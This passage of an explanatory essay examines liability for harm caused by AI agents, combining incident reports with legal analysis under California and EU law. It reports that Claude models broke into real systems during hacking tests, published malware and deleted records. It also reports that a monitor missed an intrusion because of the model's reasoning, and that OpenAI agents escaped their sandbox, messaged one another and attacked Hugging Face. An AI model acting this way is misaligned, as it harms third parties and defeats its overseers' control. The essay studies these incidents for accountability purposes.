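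Four Claude models got into real systems this way. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into systems unrelated to the exercises.

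Anthropic was the developer, and it was also the operator because it wrote the prompts and ran the tests. Irregular was the closest thing to an integrator. Neither company knew that the machines were online, so the models' access to the internet was mistaken access. That error put real companies within the models' reach, but the models' access to the victims' systems was self-obtained, because nobody had given it to them, even by accident.

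### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents known at that point "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. The exercise required the models to attack something, and the prompts said that the internet was unavailable but not which systems were off limits. Such tests also often include realistic details, so a target could look real without being real. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic found encouraging.

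On that reading, most of the responsibility would belong to whoever set up the environment, much as in the connection argument. Anthropic didn't use that reading to blame Irregular. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a promise about repairs rather than an admission of blame.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, but still said that the set-up had contributed to the models' behaviour. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It now found *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

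The July report relied on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Crane ran into a similar problem when he asked the agent at PocketOS to explain itself, but Anthropic could also rerun its models.

### Rerunning the record

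The researchers ran an experimental version of the but-for test. They took the log of an intrusion, cut it off at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read and let the model continue. They did this many times and compared the results with reruns of the unaltered log.

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it mistook them for a simulation, the researchers added clearer signs that the systems were real at the point where it was about to settle on publishing the malicious software. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added signs, which suggests that mistaking the systems for a simulation was not the only cause.

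Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence out of context. Separate copies of the model, given one piece at a time, classified 79% of what it had encountered as coming from real systems. During the intrusion, its output clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its actions. These results are the main reason to doubt the July reading, although a plain statement that the site was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing there. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

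Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It wrote that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

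The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When the researchers reran the model from that point in the log, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

But the reruns also suggest that the people who designed the tests were partly responsible. The same internal model had gone looking for other targets after the test environment automatically shut down the one it was supposed to attack. When the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of that shutdown every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but an error in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. Because of that error, it would be unfair to blame that intrusion entirely on the model's training.

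Instructions helped too, but not reliably. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell models what not to access, rather than what they supposedly can't access. If somebody has connected the machine to the internet by mistake, an instruction not to use the internet still applies, but a statement that there is no internet is false.

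A weakness of reruns is that the earlier part of the log stays the same. A model that has already spent hours attacking things may continue partly because of what it has already done. For the same reason, giving a newer model an older model's log doesn't show whether the newer model would have got into that position.

### The replica

Anthropic built a replica in which other software simulated the internet and the people on it. The exercise could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

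A separate test used ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. Together, the two tests give these results:

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to get past the limits in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
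| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Since every model faced the same kind of situation, differences this large must come mostly from the models, and so from how Anthropic trained them. However, which model is safer depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get past the limits in the programming tasks, but it did more harm in the hacking exercise than the older Opus 4.6.

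The programming results are also relevant to the PocketOS deletion, which involved Opus 4.6. That model often tried to cross boundaries, but Sonnet 4.6 did so more often, so Opus 4.6 doesn't look unusual for its generation. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried much less often, but the rate for Mythos 5 was not much lower. If the models behave the same way outside the tests, Anthropic's training explains part of what happened at PocketOS, along with the stray token and Railway's lack of a delay. The table doesn't show how competitors' models would have behaved.

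The biggest problem with the replica is that it was a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people it was dealing with, were fake. We wouldn't call a trainee pilot reckless for crashing a flight simulator on purpose, and some of the newer models' harmful actions may be no worse than that.

Still, Mythos 5 also wrote that nothing was real when it was on the real internet. A model that does harm whenever it reaches that conclusion is dangerous if it can't tell a simulation from the real world. The newer models reached it less often and were less likely to do severe harm when they did.

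The percentages themselves are less informative. The software that ran the replica was meant to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. It also responded to what each model did, so no two runs were exactly alike. Anthropic doesn't know how often agents face an impossible task and unclear permissions in their ordinary work. A water company therefore couldn't conclude that Mythos 5.1 had a one-in-three chance of harming its town.

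### What Anthropic could have done differently in training

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks that the company had made impossible, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The second was not, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version. Early tests had shown that it behaved slightly worse than the first, though within the usual variation, and employees had found it much more usable.

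Anthropic now says that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. To check, the researchers restarted training from a point midway through, using a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

This is unusually direct evidence about a developer's part. Anthropic had control, because it chose this version over a better-behaved one, but it had limited knowledge of the risk. It had only weak evidence that the practice tasks made models lazy and little evidence that they helped, and it had not found misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. The choice therefore looks more like poor judgement under uncertainty than like knowingly releasing a dangerous model, though preferring usability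 to caution counts against the company. A developer that made the same choice now would have a much weaker excuse.

Another experiment isolated the effect of training more clearly. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and the seven other Claude models tested never did.

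Anthropic has an interest in these results, because the newer models it sells do well in most of them. But the September assessment is more critical of the company than the July one, and a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the intrusions for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's logs and staff. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers were getting access to internal systems for safety reviews. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of this kind should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Investigators need these facts to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in how it was set up.

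### Why the connection still mattered

Anthropic also says that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The models can still be at fault, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Comparing models in a replica shows how much the choice of model matters once the connection is open, but it can't show that the connection was unimportant, because every model in the replica had an open connection.

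For these tests, isolation would have been the better safeguard. It would have protected outsiders from any model that couldn't break out, whereas replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would have left a substantial risk, judging by the replica. Checking the connection before each test would also have been easier than retraining a model.

C is in a different position because it buys an agent to connect it to something. C can narrow the connection, for instance by leaving out the "off" setting, but an agent with no connection would be useless to it. The more an agent has to be able to do, the more depends on how the developer trained it.

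The operator's checks may also depend on the developer's work. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the log of the Mythos 5 intrusion, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, also an AI model, to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the pump case, B's software might similarly approve the "off" command because A's model had described the pump as a spare. B would be at fault for trusting the description, even though it came from A's model.

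### When the access was deliberate

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

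Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35 (about 3%). The five remaining models took none in a combined 44 runs. These results fit Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was an outlier, and they come from tests run on the real internet by a body that doesn't sell models.

The percentages make the result look clearer than it is, because the runs weren't fully independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

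AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and there was no live monitoring specifically for the tests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

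The connection argument is supposed to be strongest for granted access, and AISI bears responsibility for giving models without filters an open connection and too little supervision. But it gave all seven models the same kind of connection, and nearly all the trouble came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's training explains much of why that model in particular behaved this way, though AISI's decision is why such behaviour could reach real people.

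### When the models obtained the access

OpenAI's models had no direct internet access during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure. The attack can hardly be blamed on a decision to connect them, except that OpenAI had let them reach that software to install what they needed. But OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the integrator, so few others could be responsible.

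OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to both misaligned models and missing safeguards. To measure the effect of a model's surroundings, OpenAI gave models the same kind of hacking exercise with the software and standing instructions from ChatGPT. In this setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic's replica did the reverse, keeping the situation the same and changing the model. OpenAI's hundredfold drop can't be compared with Anthropic's drop from 82% to about 30% to show that the surroundings matter more than the model, because the companies ran different tests on different models, and OpenAI reported how far the tendency *can* fall, not an average. With other models or surroundings, the comparison could easily go the other way.

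OpenAI's result implies that a model may behave well inside its developer's product and much worse inside that of a customer like B. If A knows that its model is safe only with certain instructions and checks around it, A should tell B, and B should hesitate to remove them.

OpenAI also had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, its security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused and blocked one of their routes, but the leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then resumed the tests. The particular flaw was hard to foresee, but by July OpenAI could have foreseen that the agents would look for another way out.

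Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and describes agents that joined in even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. So these agents can't have acted only because they misunderstood their instructions. According to OpenAI, other agents found the same messages and declined to take part.

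Bad test design also contributed. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been working on impossible exercises, which METR says was unintentional. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed had never been solved by any of its models. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's other claims, so OpenAI is the only source for the hundredfold figure.

### When the parties are separate

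In all these tests, professionals measured how well models could hack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, came closer to everyday use. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, stored files and the power to run commands on a computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the framework that Andrew used at his gym.

In the first case, someone who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole local email setup, but the message remained on the email provider's server. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the owner who hadn't restricted who could give the agent orders, the makers of the framework who allowed it such broad powers, or the company that trained the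 model.

Watching one agent do this once can't answer their question, but the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI used could answer part of it. Researchers could repeat the request with a different model, then with a framework that asks the owner before anything drastic, and then with an instruction to obey only the owner. If any of these changes reliably saved the email set-up, we would know that the party able to make that change could have prevented the damage. We would still have to ask what that party knew, because an owner who didn't know that a stranger could give the agent orders has a better excuse than a framework maker who had seen it happen before.

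## What courts, legislatures and regulators have decided

Judges rarely have experiments like these, and people who have lost money or been injured can't wait for someone to run them. Courts and legislatures have to settle whom those people can claim from, often without deciding who was most to blame.

### Paying first and paying in the end

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, even though the insurer has done nothing wrong. Parliament made the insurer pay first so that victims wouldn't have to prove a fault in the carmaker's software. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not deserve much blame either if the law makes it pay however careful it was.

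The think tank interface cites a later statute, the Automated Vehicles Act, as a model for AI agents. It says the Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough, and that liability should shift in the same way when an agent leaves its user little control. The comparison fits someone who asks an agent to book a gym class better than it fits C, because C could choose how much control to keep.

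When several parties contribute to the same harm, many legal systems apply *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose A and C are equally at fault for a loss of $100,000 and the victim sues only C. C has to pay the full $100,000 and can then claim $50,000 from A. If A is bankrupt, C bears the whole loss despite being only half at fault. A contract between A and C can change how they divide the loss, but it doesn't normally reduce what the victim can claim.

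### The business that uses the system

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the lower fare after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to give it to him. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

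*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) treats *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a potential precedent for a duty of care over the chatbots that companies use. The tribunal found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to consider who had built the chatbot. The case therefore supports making C the first party liable to the households, but it doesn't show that A or B should avoid paying a share.

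Schneier also argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, disagrees in *Agentic AI*, because an agent in the legal sense is a person and an AI agent is an IT system. The distinction matters when an AI agent exceeds its authority. People are generally not liable for a human agent who acts outside the authority they gave or appeared to give, and employers are generally not liable for an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own". If these rules covered software, C could argue that an agent that logged in with an engineer's password was on a frolic. Mallesons advises organisations to assume they will be liable anyway, though it notes that Australian courts have yet to give specific guidance.

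Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also holds a business responsible for what its AI agent does, just as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

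The CMA says without qualification that a business will be responsible if its AI agent does something illegal, although its comparison with employees, read literally, would include the frolic exception. A business that buys an agent may also break the law if it doesn't check that the supplier trained it properly. So a business can't use its supplier's carelessness as an excuse, at least towards its customers. But this is guidance on consumer law and wouldn't decide a claim by someone who was never a customer.

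Agents that act for consumers are harder to fit into this pattern, because customers connect the agents to their bank accounts themselves. On 30 October 2026 the DRCF, a joint forum of the four regulators responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing legal frameworks apply to "personal AI agents". In a follow-up letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring these products to market (DRCF, 2026). That puts some of the duties on the supplier, even though the customer makes the connection.

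Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, then reminded financial firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. But a software company can also become a regulated business. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that some agent products may need the FCA's authorisation at launch, and that others may need it as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, arranging loans or investing. If B's agent did these things for consumers, B might itself have to answer to the FCA.

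Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that different organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which makes it harder to tell which of them is the controller, or whether several are.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position to the British regulators. His view is that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that at an event on 25 September 2026 he compared agents to tools and objected to humanising language that shields companies from liability.

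Ferguson is more reluctant to hold a developer liable for what its customers do. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and the FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. But in September 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR after agents had got out of their test environments. This is consistent with his position on Rytr, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running those tests themselves, whereas Rytr's customers would have posted any fake reviews. Neither case shows what the FTC would do about A, whose customer's customer connected the pump.

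### The company that supplies the system

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier compares Google to a newspaper because the summaries rewrite other people's words, whereas ordinary search only links to them. He acknowledged that same month that the ruling might not hold.

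Google developed the model, ran it and published its output, so the court didn't have to choose between companies. The court's answer to the defence about users is more relevant to the pump, because it suggests that a court may give little weight to a developer's general warning that its model makes mistakes. But the German case was about publishing false statements, and C knew far more about the pump than a person searching the web knows about the subject of a summary.

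In *Mobley v. Workday*, the software's developer and its users are separate companies. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge also let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither decision established that the software discriminates.

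The connection argument implies that the employers took on responsibility when they let the software reject people. Under the judge's reasoning, that delegation could also make the supplier liable, without releasing the employers. This reasoning might not apply to a pump, because American discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents and ordinary negligence law works differently.

The legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep a hidden influence over agents that are supposed to work for somebody else, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a developer might set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share their revenue with the developer. Agency law has no category for such a developer, so Lee proposes adapting the duties of loyalty that agents already owe.

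### American proposals

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws. But Bessent was talking about the companies that create AI, while Ferguson was warning businesses that use agents. Legal experts cited by Stanciuc say it is unclear whether the creator or the business using the agent would be liable under existing law.

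Responsibility is particularly hard to assign when an agent obtains access for itself. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. If an agent breaks into a controller while trying to save electricity, no person intended the break-in, and the agent isn't a person. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for developers, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That wouldn't be true of every such case, because a victim might still show that a company was negligent, but it could be true where every company took reasonable care.

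Two proposals in Congress would make developers liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would in effect create a negligence rule, making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill goes further and would in effect impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

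Strict liability looks unlikely without a law that imposes it. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Anat Lior, another legal scholar, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

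Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026) in the summer of 2026. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it is not yet law. It would mainly require consumer agents to act only within a documented, limited authorisation that the user can withdraw, and to keep records of what they do. It would also create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

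The records could settle factual disputes like the one over the gym's waiting list. If a user's authorisation covered only their own bookings, a log showing that the agent cancelled somebody else's would make it hard to say that the user had allowed it. Ferguson has similarly said that audit trails show what really happened. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that most enterprises can't prove who authorised an agent and what it was permitted to do.

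### Several companies at once

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

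In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the losses at $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its share, about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

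The jury had to divide a fixed total of fault between Tesla and the driver, McGee, which Kiener says we should not do with blame, so the 33% doesn't measure how blameworthy Tesla was. The jury put twice as much of the fault on McGee but punished only Tesla, because McGee had settled with the victims before the trial and the jurors could not punish him. The verdict does show that a company can be held liable even when a human was in charge of its system and behaved badly.

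#### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the pump example, this wording clearly covers A and C, and almost certainly covers B.

AB 316 creates no new liability. A victim still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and the statute expressly leaves defendants their other defences. They can present evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen, and they can argue that somebody else was more at fault. A company may argue that it could not have foreseen a command, but not that the agent decided to send it. These arguments can be hard to separate when nobody foresaw the command because the agent chose it. Courts will have to decide whether a defendant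 is offering evidence about its own knowledge or restating the forbidden argument.

AB 316 also doesn't settle which of several companies should pay. Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that this will matter more as agents start to delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose B's agent passes the job of cutting electricity costs to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent to control the pump. Nobody at C or B chose that combination. Product liability law has rules for the maker of a product and the makers of its parts, but they assume that somebody decided in advance which parts to use. If nobody recorded what the agents sent one another, the households may be unable to prove which company contributed what.

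Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handover and a way to trace each agent to its developer. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. Victims would then have one identifiable defendant, usually B, though B might need to recover most of what it paid from companies whose agents it had never tested.

### The European Union's two laws

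The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm happens. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties overlap on purpose. For oversight, for instance, a provider can build an approval step into the system, but only the deployer can choose and train the person who approves actions.

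A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes it high-risk by changing its purpose. The original provider must normally give the new one information and technical help, but not if it had clearly said that customers must not make its system high-risk.

This is the closest the AI Act comes to the connection argument. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a dangerous new use takes on the legal duties that would otherwise fall to the system's maker. But most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. After the 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, and later for some products. The Act also doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive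 that would have made it easier for them to sue. AIhub counts the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation.

Compensation for injuries will instead depend largely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product. The new directive includes software, whether it is installed or used over the internet, and exempts only free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

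Manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof that they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. The maker of a component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, but has a defence if the defect came from the larger product's design or its manufacturer's instructions.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. When no safety rule defines "substantial", the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new danger or increase an existing one. The manufacturer's statements to customers about what they could do with the product therefore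 matter a good deal.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several. A manufacturer can't reduce the victim's claim by pointing to another company's mistake, though it can try to recover some of the money from that company afterwards. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

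### The pump in California

Suppose that when the town's water comes back, a surge of pressure bursts a kitchen pipe, and a resident slips on the wet floor and breaks her hip. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $300,000, and a jury values her pain and suffering at another $200,000. The jury finds all three companies negligent and assigns 60% of the fault to C, 30% to A and 10% to B.

None of them could have defended itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. C could have told the jury that A had a flawed model, and A could have replied that C ignored CISA's advice. That advice isn't law, but a jury can treat it as evidence of what a careful water company would do. The resident's lawyer might also have used Lior's argument that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's software. A court could arguably infer fault in the same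 way when an agent cuts off a town's water to save electricity.

In negligence cases, California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering, for which each defendant pays only its own share. The table shows what each company would pay in the end, after claiming contributions from the others:

| Situation | C pays | A pays | B pays | Resident receives |
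|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, all three can pay | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| California, C has no money | $0 | $285,000 | $95,000 | $380,000 |
| Florida's rule, C has no money | $0 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

When C has no money, A and B must cover all $300,000 of the resident's economic losses, split in proportion to their fault. A pays $225,000 of that, plus $60,000 for its share of the pain and suffering. A therefore pays 57% of her total loss, although the jury found it responsible for 30%. Under Florida's rule, A would pay 30%, and the resident would go without most of her compensation.

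How the agent got its access would affect the jury's percentages, because AB 316 still allows evidence about foreseeability. C's share would probably be larger if C had connected the pump deliberately, and A's share would probably be larger if the agent had found a password in an old file.

The resident could also claim that the model or service was a defective product. California makes sellers of defective products strictly liable, but American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A café's lost trade is a purely financial loss, and in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the state's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims for such losses by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away.

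### The pump in the European Union

If the same accident happened in an EU country, and A and B had put their products on the market after 9 December 2026, the resident could claim under the new directive against B, as the manufacturer of the agent, and against A, whose model is a component of it. She would have to show that the agent was defective, but not that anyone had been careless. The presumptions would help her if the evidence was too technical. C's missing approval step wouldn't reduce what B owed her, but after paying her, B could try to recover money from C under national law.

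A would have a defence if the defect lay in B's design, for example if B's software ran every command without checking it. A might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. That argument would be difficult to make if the agent had used a stolen password, since developers have published accounts of agents doing similar things.

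The directive would not normally apply to C, which used the agent but didn't make it. C would become liable as a manufacturer only if connecting the pump counted as a substantial modification. It would count if B had sold the agent for office work and had not considered industrial equipment in its risk assessment, because the connection would give the agent a new purpose and create a new danger. The resident could then claim against C on the same terms as against B. If B had advertised the agent to water companies, B would have expected this use, and the resident would need to show that C had been negligent or had broken a contract.

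The AI Act might lead to a similar result. It lists safety components in the supply of water as a high-risk use, so C would have become the provider of a high-risk system if it had turned an office agent into such a component. C could argue that the agent was there to save electricity and had no safety function. The town could reply that anything able to cut off the water affects people's safety. The dispute would have little practical effect for now, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

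Most people in the town would only have lost their water supply. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so residents couldn't use it to claim for the inconvenience, and the café couldn't use it to claim for lost trade. They would have to rely on national law, and above all on their contracts with C. C would therefore answer first for the most common loss, but the resident who broke a hip might find it easiest to claim against B.
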